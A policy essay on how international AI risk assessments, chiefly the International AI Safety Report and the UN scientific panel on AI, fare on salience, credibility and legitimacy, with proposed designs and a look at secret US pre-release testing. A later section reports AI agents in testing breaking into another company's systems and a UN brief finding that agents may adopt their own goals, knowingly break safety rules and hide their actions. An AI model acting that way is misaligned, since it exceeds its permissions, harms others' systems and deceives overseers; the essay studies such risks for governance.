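Bengio first kept AI company representatives out of the interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), to avoid conflicts of interest, but recognized that companies also do much of the research. He then invited them to submit evidence. Fourteen companies reviewed the 2025 edition, including Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu, and 18 reviewed the next, including OpenAI but not Zhipu. On its official web page for the 2025 edition, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, the UK government states that there was "no industry or government influence over the content", but it also mentions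 "valuable input" from industry leaders. It would be more accurate to say that companies and governments could influence the text but not control it.

The experts are open about uncertainty. In 2025 they reported that some specialists considered loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest risk that deserved attention because the harm could be so great. In 2026 they wrote that the evidence is robust for some risks, such as harm from AI-generated media, but consists of laboratory studies, modelling and theory for others. They added forecasts and four scenarios for 2030, from stagnation to much faster progress. A range that wide gives a finance ministry little help in planning next year's budget.

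Bengio's public role could affect credibility more than any of this. He told the Security Council that it faced "an unprecedented threat" from AI that its makers cannot control. Readers who disagree may suspect him of tilting the text toward his own strong views, since he has final control of the wording. The 2026 edition carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the chair's views, and over 100 other people had a chance to object. But an official who knows Bengio mainly from his speeches may not read the disclaimer.

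### Who took part, and who stayed out

Twenty-nine nations nominated members of the panel for *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Three of the 29 are African (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) and three are Latin American (Brazil, Chile and Mexico). More than 160 United Nations members had no nominee, including Russia, South Africa, Pakistan and Argentina. The panel reflects the list of governments that the UK invited to Bletchley Park in 2023, so those left out then have had no seat since.

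China has had a nominee on the panel for all three editions. The United States had one for the first two. The UK government's July 2025 list of panel members, titled *International AI Safety Report*, still included a lawyer from the US Department of Commerce, but the 2026 edition names no American panel member. Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on earlier drafts and declined to back the final version. It is unclear whether the US government disliked the contents or was just withdrawing from international agreements, as it did from the Paris climate agreement in January 2026.

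The American decision looks more like a problem of salience and politics than of legitimacy. Axios (2025) quotes Vice President JD Vance telling the Paris summit that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". He was objecting to the subject rather than the fairness of the process. A panel member who objected to a particular finding could also have asked for a printed dissent. Under the IPCC's consensus rules, an objection from such a powerful government might have stopped the summary. The experts on the AI report published without American agreement, but they lost the backing of the country where most of the leading developers are based.

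The UK's role may trouble governments that distrust it. The British state owns the copyright, a British ministry publishes the report in its own research series, and British officials run the secretariat. The UK has promised to provide the secretariat only until participating countries agree on a permanent international home, but it was still doing so in 2026. Some outsiders take the report for a British document. *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* (Ali, 2025) called the 2025 edition a "U.K. government report".

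Pouget and colleagues write that the UK established the rules unilaterally, whereas the UK government says that the chair and the panel agreed to them. Both could be true if British officials drafted the rules and the panel accepted them afterwards. The report's legitimacy depends partly on whether the panel could have changed the rules, and in particular whether it could have limited the chair's powers.

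The interim edition printed dissenting views from only one panel member, Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish nominee. He thought the tone was "excessively negative" and could leave the impression that the outlook for humanity was bleak whatever anyone did. He did not say that any finding was false, but he feared that the tone would reduce the report's effect on policymakers, since officials who believe that nothing will help have no reason to act.

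Seoighe also asked for future editions to assess AI's effects on education, democracy and the spread of information, and called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission. The experts partly answered the complaint about tone. One key finding of the 2025 edition is that "AI does not happen to us", because people's choices will determine its future, although the interim edition had already made a similar point. The project moved away from what Seoighe wanted on human rights, since the 2026 edition leaves such broader concerns mostly to other assessments. The printed dissent shows that the procedure lets a critic be heard, but it doesn't show that the critic has much influence.

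### Has it changed any decisions?

There is little documented evidence that the report has changed what any government does, though governments have paid attention to it. British, French, South Korean and Indian ministers have written forewords, and panel members are supposed to promote the findings at home. The Australian Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), a web page, summarizes the findings and names the Australians who contributed.

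The Paris summit in February 2025 suggests that a shared assessment was not enough to produce a shared policy. The summit took place within weeks of the publication of the report's second edition, and participants were supposed to build on the consensus reached at Bletchley Park. Instead, according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* from RUSI, a British defence think tank, the meeting "revealed deep fractures". Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration* reports that even the UK, which had commissioned the report, did not sign the summit's declaration. This does not show that anyone rejected the science, since a government can accept every finding and still dislike a declaration.

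The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the most promising candidate for real influence by the report. Companies that sign the code promise, among other things, to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*). Bengio, Marietje Schaake and Matthias Samwald were the three chairs who drafted its chapter on safety and security (AI Frontiers, 2025, *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*). Schaake was also a senior adviser to the report, and Daniel Privitera, the lead writer of the report's first two editions, was a vice-chair for the code.

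This overlap gives the report a plausible route to influence. The Harvard team found that taking part in an assessment can change people's minds whatever the final text contains, and Bengio, Schaake and Privitera may have taken ideas from one project to the other. But they were experts on AI risk before either project began, and might have written the same chapter without the report. To show that the report made a difference, a researcher would need to find a provision that the drafters added or changed because of it.

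The evidence dilemma has spread further. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) describes a similar warning from the UN AI panel, that clear evidence may arrive only after the chance to act has passed. The Harvard team's broad definition of influence includes new ways of framing an issue. However, Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, so he may have brought the idea with him. The evidence of influence would be stronger if a finance ministry or a parliament with no ties to either body had used the dilemma to justify a decision.

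## How does the UN scientific panel on AI measure up to the three conditions?

The UN General Assembly, where every member state has a seat, established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus in August 2025. The panel therefore began with much wider consent than the International AI Safety Report, which has never had nominees from most countries. But governments reached consensus partly by leaving difficult procedural questions open, and critics have since used those gaps to challenge the panel's independence.

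### Mandate and members

Under the panel's founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), 40 experts assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. They publish one summary report a year, which must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it, and can add "thematic briefs" when they see a need. They present the report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the same resolution created as a yearly meeting of governments and other interested groups.

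Members serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve. According to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, negotiators added the limit on nationalities and the ban on UN staff in the third draft, along with a stricter duty to disclose conflicts of interest.

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Three UN bodies reviewed the applications, and Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 19 women and 21 men. The members elected as co-chairs Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

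Eight of the panel's 40 members are African, whereas the latest AI Safety Report had three African nominees. But four of those eight have posts at universities in Europe or North America, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members*. At least eight members of the panel have posts at American universities, although only two are listed as American. Counts by nationality and by place of work also differ for the IPCC's authors.

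The General Assembly normally approves such lists without dispute, but the United States asked for a recorded vote. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) reports that on 12 February 117 countries voted for the 40 members, while the United States and Paraguay voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, reports that the delegate also called the selection "nontransparent" and feared that authoritarian governments might influence such international bodies.

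Ukraine supported the panel but objected to its Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, a managing director at the state-owned Sberbank. Replacing him might have satisfied Ukraine. The United States doubted that the UN should be doing this work at all, so a better choice of members would probably not have changed its position.

### The bargain over independence

Negotiators disagreed about how much influence governments should have over the panel. Tony Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, described the dispute in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, in June 2026. He wrote that developing countries wanted governments to have a light role in guiding the panel's administration and governance, and more say in nominating experts. Richer countries, he wrote, "fervently opposed" any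 channel through which governments might influence the panel.

Under the Harvard team's three conditions, guidance from governments would help the panel's salience and legitimacy, while distance from them would help its credibility. Richer countries wanted more distance, and the final text is closer to their position. Governments can nominate candidates, and the co-chairs hear delegates' views in the General Assembly up to twice a year, but unlike at the IPCC, governments don't approve the outline or wording of reports.

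Both sides wanted to keep technology companies at a distance. Yet Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology firms (Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce, according to the UN's list). The resolution bans UN employees from the panel but not company employees. Companies have much of the expertise on advanced AI, which is a reason to include their employees, but doing so is hard to reconcile with the distance that governments said they wanted.

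Governments also wanted protection from the UN itself, because its agencies compete for responsibilities and shrinking donations. Oweke writes that member states did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat and preferred to draw on several agencies. In practice, that office coordinates the secretariat with help from other agencies' staff.

The resolution provided no new money for the panel. At a press conference, a reporter asked Guterres how the UN could support the panel when it was running out of funds, and he said he had no doubt about finding donors. The donors so far are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose money came from the technology industry. Spain also helped lead the negotiations on the resolution and offered to host the panel's first in-person meeting. None of this shows that donors have influenced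 the findings, but a body that depends on a few donors has to do more to show its independence than one with a regular budget.

The biggest gap is in procedure. The resolution does not specify who reviews drafts, how members settle disagreements, or how many of them have to approve a text. Oweke says governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague resolution to get a deal. At the IPCC, a meeting of all member governments decides such rules. The UN AI panel's co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to both write and apply them.

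When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members, Britain's representative urged them to agree on and publish rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. They do not appear to have published any.

### The preliminary report

The panel's members had about four months between their first meeting and publication. They met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. The UN had planned to present the panel's first annual report in July 2026, but the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) called the document it released on 1 July "preliminary".

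The report covers seven areas:

- the science of AI and where it is heading;
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture;
- the economy;
- security, systems and the environment;
- human rights, information and democracy;
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety;
- management, governance and reliability.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* warns mainly that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities, according to the report's web page.

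This range makes the report more salient to developing countries than an assessment limited to the most advanced systems. For example, a health minister can learn that an AI system helped screen over 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and that the screening prevented blindness because a network of clinics already existed to treat patients. A labour minister can compare the United States, where employment of young workers in occupations exposed to AI fell by about 15%, with Denmark, where researchers found almost no effect. According to the report, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China has 15%, and all other countries together have 10%.

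It is less useful to a minister deciding what to do about that. The panel mentions local data centres, shared research programmes and a global fund for AI. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* argues that a country could build its own data centres and still depend on Nvidia's chips, Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, and OpenAI's models. The panel is vague partly because its mandate does not allow it to tell governments which policies to adopt.

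Guterres was under no such restriction. At the launch, he told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). This may have helped attract attention, but a government sceptical of regulation could now regard the report as part of a campaign.

The first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July, five days after the report appeared, so small delegations had little time to study it. The co-chairs had described the report as a common baseline for governments everywhere, according to Mila, the Canadian research institute that Bengio founded. There is little public evidence of what delegations thought of it, and none that a government changed a policy because of it. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported the panel's findings without criticism. This suggests that the Chinese government did not object to them, but it is not evidence that the government intends to act on them.

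Another UN initiative could easily have led delegates to think that technology executives were involved in the panel. Common Dreams, an American news site, reported that the UN and its telecommunications agency would convene a separate AI commission in Geneva on 8 July, the day after the Dialogue ended. Salesforce's chief executive was to be a co-chair and Amazon's a member.

Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) predicted that the new UN bodies would be mostly powerless but could set global agendas. If so, their influence would first show in what governments discuss, and it is too early to look for new laws.

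### The criticism from Umeå

On 8 July five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued that the panel had not shown how it secures its independence, so readers have to take this on trust (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*). They stress that they have no evidence that anyone has captured the panel.

The report names the panel's donors but not the amounts, the conditions, or the split between cash and help in kind. Members have to disclose their interests to the UN, but the public can't see the disclosures. Tucker and colleagues note that the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps them confidential and has a standing committee review them. The UN AI panel doesn't publish declarations and, as far as outsiders can tell, has no such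 committee.

Their second complaint is that the report hides disagreement. The panel describes its job as documenting both consensus and disagreement among scientists, but the report presents a "broad consensus" and adds only that no member is expected to endorse every point. The criticism is partly fair, because readers cannot tell which points members disputed or how many disagreed, although the report does present conflicting findings side by side, such as those on jobs in the United States and Denmark. By contrast, members of the International AI Safety Report's government panel can print their objections.

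The third complaint, made by Tucker and colleagues, is that the preliminary report's claims about capabilities rely heavily on evidence from AI developers or people close to them. The report itself warns that the companies under evaluation design most of the safety tests, so that assurance "largely depends on developer goodwill". Tucker and colleagues cite test scores and the estimated growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. These are not the best examples, because much of this evidence comes from Epoch AI and METR, research groups that do not build the models.

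The flyingpenguin blog post *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI* has a better example. The UN report's box on dangerous cyber capabilities takes its claims about Anthropic's Mythos model from two Anthropic web pages and a post by Mozilla, which took part in Anthropic's project. The AI Safety Report marks company sources with an asterisk, but the UN panel's reference list does not.

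Finally, Tucker and colleagues ask why the report emphasizes advanced AI and catastrophic risk over the everyday harms of existing systems. They suspect that this reflects the research interests of the panel's most prominent members. The report's main findings only partly show this emphasis. Two of the eight are mostly about advanced capabilities and AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Most of the others deal with matters such as concentrated power, unequal access and human rights. The panel has not explained how it chose or ranked its subjects, so nobody can check whether its members' research interests influenced the selection.

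The Umeå group proposed five remedies, the first three for the panel and the last two for governments and the UN secretariat:

1. Publish the method for weighing evidence, choosing priorities and deciding when members disagree.
2. Publish meeting summaries, submitted evidence and replies to expert comments.
3. Present competing views openly and state how confident the experts are in each finding.
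4. Publish members' interests and the terms of all donations, with a standing committee to manage conflicts and rules on when members must withdraw.
5. Pool the donations, and separate the scientific work from the UN office that runs the secretariat.

One of the critics, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. She and others at the lab had also sent the UN their own proposals for the panel's rules (Dignum, Dignum and colleagues, 2025, *Submission to the United Nations to identify the terms of reference*). They know the subject well, but may also be quicker to notice where the UN did not do what they had hoped. Tech Policy Press, which published the criticism, disclosed that it too has received money from the Omidyar Network.

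The panel has answered one of the questions raised about it, whether governments would filter its findings. The UN now states that the findings "are not subject to UN review or approval" and that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work. The staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on content, though the United Nations University employs them. The panel does not appear to have answered the questions about interests, disagreement and priorities.

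In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts". These ties do not show that anyone changed a finding, but there would have been less to expose if the panel had published its members' interests and the terms of its funding from the start.

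### A brief in two months

The panel's first thematic brief tested whether the panel could respond quickly to events. It appeared on 21 September 2026, about two months after AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another American AI company. According to the press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), the brief's main conclusion is that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people will keep control of more capable agents. The panel thinks current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety rules and hide what they have done.

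The timing made the brief salient. World leaders were gathering in New York for the General Assembly, and Bengio attended a Security Council meeting on AI two days later. An IPCC report takes years, and by then people who work on AI would have considered the incident outdated.

Publishing quickly left the panel with less evidence and less time for checking. Its mandate is to analyse existing research, but scientists had published little about an event only two months old. The web page for the panel's brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, lists its sources as disclosures by the two companies, an independent investigation by METR, and wider research. Oweke had pointed out in June that briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. The panel released this one as an "advance unedited version" and promised to post updates alongside the earlier versions.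 Readers can tell from that label that the text may change, but not whether outside scientists had reviewed the findings.

The panel also showed caution by not estimating how likely a severe loss of control is, and by describing safety practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options rather than recommendations.

The main published objection, from Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, is that the brief's framing treats a company's poor security and oversight as a technical problem with the model. They would rather hold companies liable for the damage. They also object to the brief's language. The panel says words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand and do not imply a humanlike mind, but elsewhere it describes agents that "willingly took the risk" of losing a reward for the good of the group.

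The two sides disagree more about which cause matters most than about what happened. The panel's press release calls overlooked cybersecurity the "immediate lesson", and the brief discusses liability, though it finds that proving causation and defining reasonable care would be difficult. A company can both train an agent badly and guard it badly, but the cause a government emphasizes can affect its policy. A minister who thinks the main problem is training may fund research, while one who blames negligence may draft a liability law.

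Reviewers with a background in law or corporate regulation might have raised this objection before publication, but waiting for them could have meant missing the leaders' meeting. A published rule on who reviews a brief, and for how long, would at least have shown that the panel did not make that choice under deadline pressure.

The choice of subject also raised the question of priorities again. In July the panel had named the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance as likely topics for briefs. It left room for others, and the incident was clearly important, but the first brief covered the risk that already interested the panel's best-known member most.

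### Five audiences

Nobody has asked these audiences to rate the panel, so a judgement has to rely on what they have said and done in public.

| Audience | Salience | Credibility | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing countries | High for the report, lower for the brief | Few public doubts | Fairly high, though they wanted more say |
| United States | High in subject, but the government rejects the forum | Government fears authoritarian influence | Low for the government |
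| China | Fairly high | Few public doubts | Fairly high |
| AI companies | High | Unknown | Unknown |
| Researchers outside the panel | High | Disputed | Disputed |

Developing countries have the most reason to want the panel to succeed. They had asked for a fair role in shaping AI governance, and the panel gives every government the same evidence at the same time. At the appointment vote, China asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", and Iran said that the "voice of developing countries must be heard". The July report partly addressed these demands. Developing countries could lose interest if the panel spends another year producing briefs about accidents in Californian laboratories, even if each brief is accurate.

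The American government's opposition is the biggest limit on the panel's influence, because most of the leading developers are American. The government had also declined to back the latest AI Safety Report. The panel's two American members serve in a personal capacity, so their presence does not commit the government to anything. An American official who cited the panel would be relying on a body whose members the United States had voted against. Other governments could still use the findings in their own laws, which American companies must follow to sell in those countries.

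Companies have said little in public, but the panel needs their cooperation because it has no power to demand test results. The brief relied partly on what OpenAI and Hugging Face chose to disclose. If a company thinks a brief is unfair, it can share less the next time. But if the panel softens a finding so that companies keep sharing information, it will confirm its critics' suspicions. Having company employees as members may make firms more willing to cooperate, though it may somewhat weaken the panel's standing with other researchers.

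The panel could most easily address the doubts of researchers, because many of those doubts are about procedures it can adopt itself. It has until May 2027 to do so, when it is due to present its next annual report in New York. The General Assembly may decide later that year whether to continue the panel's terms of reference. That decision could show whether governments still accept the panel, but a government can vote to keep an advisory body and go on ignoring its advice.

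## How could an assessment of advanced AI risk be built to meet all three?

Organizers of an AI assessment can copy how environmental assessors deal with people more easily than how they deal with evidence. A health minister reading about AI agents has much the same questions as a farmer hearing a seasonal forecast. She wants to know whether the findings bear on her decision, whether they are sound, and whether the experts treated her country fairly. So organizers can let users help choose the questions but not the answers, pay for delegates from poorer countries, and tie words such as "likely" to ranges of probability. Evidence is harder to deal with, for four reasons.

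### What does not carry over

AI companies hold much of the best evidence. Pouget and colleagues list test results, usage data and observed effects. The companies are also users of the assessment, since they decide how to guard their models, and its findings may lead to new rules for them. Canada's cod scientists had a milder version of this problem, because they relied on catch rates from the fleet whose catch they were helping to limit. But they also had their own surveys, whereas outside researchers cannot test a model that a company keeps to itself.

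Findings about AI also go out of date within months, as some in the AI Safety Report have. An IPCC report takes five to seven years, but the way carbon dioxide traps heat doesn't change in that time.

Governments see AI as a source of national power. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a US executive order of June 2026 treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. A country may gain far more by hiding what a model could do to a rival's power grid than by hiding its rainfall records. The best-informed governments therefore have a reason to withhold evidence from a shared assessment.

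Some of the most serious AI risks involve events that have never happened. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that insurers can check a model of flood risk against records of past floods. No such check exists for an AI catastrophe, and waiting for one to happen would defeat the purpose of the assessment. Climate scientists also make claims about the distant future, but they can support them with well-tested physics and a long record of past climates.

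The IPCC's search for consensus may be a poor model for assessing AI risk. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) cites critics who think that seeking consensus leads the IPCC to concentrate on expected outcomes and play down extreme ones. In AI, experts disagree most about extreme risks.

### Four designs

Pouget and colleagues argued in 2024, before the UN panel existed, that no single body could do everything. More participants make a report more acceptable but slow it down, and more topics attract more governments but give them more to argue about. They therefore proposed two reports:

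- The UN would work closely with governments, as the IPCC does, on a broad report about benefits and risks that might take several years.
- Independent scientists would write a report at least once a year on the risks of advanced AI alone. Governments might endorse its questions but would have little say in the text.

The UN could formally request the scientists' report and use it as a source for its own. The scientists' faster report would gain some political standing, and the UN's slower one would gain some technical depth. This arrangement requires a second institution, and coordinating the two would be a permanent problem. If they are too closely linked, a delay or political dispute in one can spread to the other.

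The faster report would also need an organization to host it, and Pouget and colleagues found no ideal candidate. Government AI safety institutes know the technology, but few countries had one. The OECD has long experience producing annual technical reports, but it has a reputation as a club of rich nations. The International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, is more independent but often raises money project by project.

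*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), from Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, proposes a UN body that combines political and scientific control. A committee of 15 to 20 experts without current ties to government or industry would draft an annual report. A council of 40 states, elected by the General Assembly, would then review it. Any state could add a footnote of dissent, but changing the text would take a two-thirds majority, or 27 votes if all 40 states took part.

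This would stop a single government from removing a sentence, as one can at the IPCC. But 27 governments could delete a true finding that embarrassed them all. The council would also have to approve the whole report by a two-thirds majority, so 14 governments could block it. Morse and colleagues accepted these risks because they thought the IPCC's consensus rule would be too slow for a yearly report.

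Bommasani would give scientists the leading role through NeurIPS, an AI research conference that more than 16,000 people attended in 2024. He would leave evidence-gathering to the International AI Safety Report, but he thought nobody was helping researchers reach a consensus on AI policy. NeurIPS could start with a standing working group, debates, surveys and a special category of papers. He suggested narrow subjects, such as which tests of a model are valid and whether the computing power used to train it is a good basis for regulation.

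Bommasani considers the objection that AI researchers disagree too much, and replies that people who disagree about the dangers may still agree on how to measure them. This is plausible for technical questions. He is less convincing when he predicts that a process that satisfies AI scientists will probably satisfy policymakers too. Many specialists admired the Global Biodiversity Assessment, but the delegates ignored it. NeurIPS also depends heavily on the AI industry for money, though he thinks conflict-of-interest rules can deal with that.

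His surveys would be useful even if NeurIPS never took on the larger role. For example, a survey could show roughly how many researchers hold each view on loss of control described in the AI Safety Report.

Jackson and colleagues report on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Some participants liked the idea of a body that would compare risk models built by independent teams, as the IPCC does with climate models. A risk model sets out the steps from an AI system's abilities to a particular harm and estimates how likely each step is. Readers can be more confident in results that are similar across teams with different assumptions, and where results differ, they can see which assumptions matter most.

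This design needs several well-funded teams, but workshop participants described the field as short of resources. They did not settle how to protect such a body from companies and governments that prefer low risk estimates. They also expected wider participation to make the body more legitimate but give interested parties more chances to apply pressure.

### What governments built

Governments ended up with two assessments, as Pouget and colleagues had hoped, but divided the work between them differently than the researchers had proposed. The UN panel publishes every year, and governments do not approve its text. Pouget and colleagues had advised the UN against a purely scientific process because it would waste the UN's main advantage, its ability to bring governments together.

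The panel is closer to the UN's committee on atomic radiation, whose reports governments review but do not approve. Pouget and colleagues thought that model would suit AI less well. Radiation science changes slowly, and the committee has members from only 31 countries and avoids economic questions.

In return, the UN panel gained speed. It could hardly have published its brief on AI agents so soon after the incident if governments had negotiated each line.

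The UN panel also has less internal structure than Morse and colleagues wanted. A draft resolution of March 2025 provided for an advisory committee of 40 members and an expert committee of 20. Morse and colleagues wanted states to fill the advisory committee, but the final resolution created a single panel of 40 individuals. Governments have no seats on it, so they cannot add footnotes. The panel also includes company employees, whom Morse and colleagues would have kept off the main expert committee and limited to three in each working group.

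The two assessments are less separate than they look. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and both have covered loss of control. When they agree, that is weaker evidence than agreement between two teams with different leaders. Pouget and colleagues recommended sharing some experts, but warned the UN against relying too much on one source for its view of advanced AI.

### An example: can people keep AI agents under their direction?

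Suppose a group of governments wants an annual assessment of whether people can keep AI agents under their direction. The design below applies the Harvard team's six mechanisms of boundary work to that task. It is an illustration, and nobody has tested whether it would work.

| Mechanism | How the assessment would use it |
|---|---|
| Accountability to both sides | Users can replace the director, and outside scientists can demand corrections |
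| Boundary object | A yearly table of how often each kind of agent exceeds its instructions, with and without safeguards |
| Participation by both sides | Hospital managers and bank supervisors help design realistic tests |
| A selectively open boundary | Users choose the questions, and experts alone write the answers |
| Translation | Staff turn "Is it safe?" into something researchers can measure |
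| Coordination | An independent body combines data from companies, government testers and universities |

The organizers would first name the users and their decisions. A regulator decides whether a company may sell an agent, a health ministry in a country with no large AI company decides whether hospitals may let an agent manage appointments, and developers decide which safeguards to add. These three groups would meet once a year to choose perhaps ten questions. Some questions would stay the same so that readers can compare years. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* stresses the need for such comparisons, because without them nobody can tell whether a policy has reduced the risk.

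The health ministry asks whether the appointment agent is safe. Staff turn this into two questions: how often the agent exceeds its instructions, and which safeguard prevents most of these incidents. Three teams then estimate the rate, in this invented case at one incident in 200 tasks, one in 1,000 and one in 5,000. A hospital that gives the agent 10,000 tasks a month should expect 50, 10 or 2 incidents, depending on which estimate is right.

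The minister can do little with such a wide range. But if all three teams find that making staff approve each cancellation prevents more incidents than checking the agent's records afterwards, she would know which safeguard to introduce first. Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of agreement may matter more for a decision than exact figures.

The data from companies are the hardest part. An intermediary that belongs to neither government nor industry could collect test results and incident reports. Jackson and colleagues mention a precedent in the Aviation Safety Reporting System, run by the US space agency NASA, which exists because companies hesitated to report problems directly to regulators. They also describe "tiered" disclosure, which the assessment could apply as follows:

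- The public sees the methods, the main assumptions and the overall results.
- A small group of approved scientists sees the detailed records.
- Only the company concerned and government testers see details that would help an attacker.

A company could correct errors and ask the intermediary to protect trade secrets, but the intermediary would publish a list of the company's requests. A company that reported a failure in good faith before fixing it would have some legal protection. If a company refused to share data, its row in the table would be blank. This would put some pressure on companies to share, though one with a bad record might prefer a blank row.

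American and Chinese companies would probably not send sensitive data to the same intermediary. Each country could instead have a national body collect the data using a common method and pass on only the totals. The Global Observatory notes that the UN already uses national self-assessments for nuclear risk, but warns that their quality can vary widely. A national body might also be lenient with its own country's companies.

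The report would state how many experts disagreed with each finding and why. Governments could add footnotes, as in the plan by Morse and colleagues, but could not vote on the text. They would feel less ownership of the findings than they do of the IPCC's, but the report would come out while the agents it describes were still in use.

The experts would publish a short update whenever a much more capable agent appeared or a serious incident contradicted an earlier assumption. Participants in the risk-modelling workshop generally preferred such triggers to a fixed calendar alone. Each update would get less review than the annual report, so it would state who had checked it.

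A council of users, half of them from countries without a leading AI company, could replace the director if the report failed to answer the agreed questions. A committee named by national science academies could require corrections if the methods were poor. The director would have to satisfy both groups, as the water managers' brokers did in Nebraska. No one paid to help design a company's safeguards could assess them, and all the experts would disclose their interests.

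These rules would bind the assessors but not the companies or the most powerful governments. Unlike the elected boards in Nebraska, the council of users could not dismiss anyone outside the assessment, such as the head of an AI company, or make the United States take part. So the design would depend on trust and on the companies' interest in a fair hearing, much as the work in Sumberjaya depended on a few trusted individuals.

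### The US arrangement for testing models before release

The United States took a very different approach in 2026, tying tests closely to decisions about new models but making very little information about the method public. President Donald Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told officials to develop classified tests of AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model. The order describes this as voluntary and rules out a licensing requirement.

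Events soon cast doubt on how voluntary the arrangement was. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, reports in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request. The think tank calls the result a de facto licensing system.

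These decisions came before officials had finished the framework, which is dated 31 July. They are good evidence that the government can hold back a model, but weaker evidence that test results persuaded it to do so.

Officials have not published the framework. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government declined to produce key documents despite an agreement in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) adds that the government withheld all 60 pages it had found, including the seven-page framework. According to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, the participating companies, which include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, know the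 details.

The tests are highly salient to the officials who decide on a release, and these officials can ask the testers how they reached a result. Other audiences have much less information. A hospital that wants to buy the model cannot tell what the tests covered, and a small developer cannot tell whether the framework will apply to its next model. In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal website Lawfare, Conner (2026) asks whether the framework lets companies share models with foreign governments. An allied government might therefore have to accept the American verdict without seeing the evidence or testing the model itself.

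The Harvard team's definition requires an assessment to be public, so the classified tests do not count as one and cannot refute the claim that an assessment needs all three attributes to have influence. But they show that a government with enough power over companies can act on expert advice without first convincing anyone else that the advice is sound or fair.

Some of the secrecy is justified. Detailed results could show attackers what to try, and a company that knew the exact tests could train its model to pass them. A columnist at Semafor argues that the government has little to hide yet, because the science of testing these models is so young. He also observes that regulators do not use secret methods to approve medicines or test cars. If the government does have little to hide, officials could publish most of the framework with little risk.

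Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a simple measure, such as a level of computing power, so developers know whether to expect a review. Officials could also publish who ran the tests, what kinds of ability the tests covered and why a model was held back. Outsiders could then judge the process more fairly, although they would still have to take the test results on trust.
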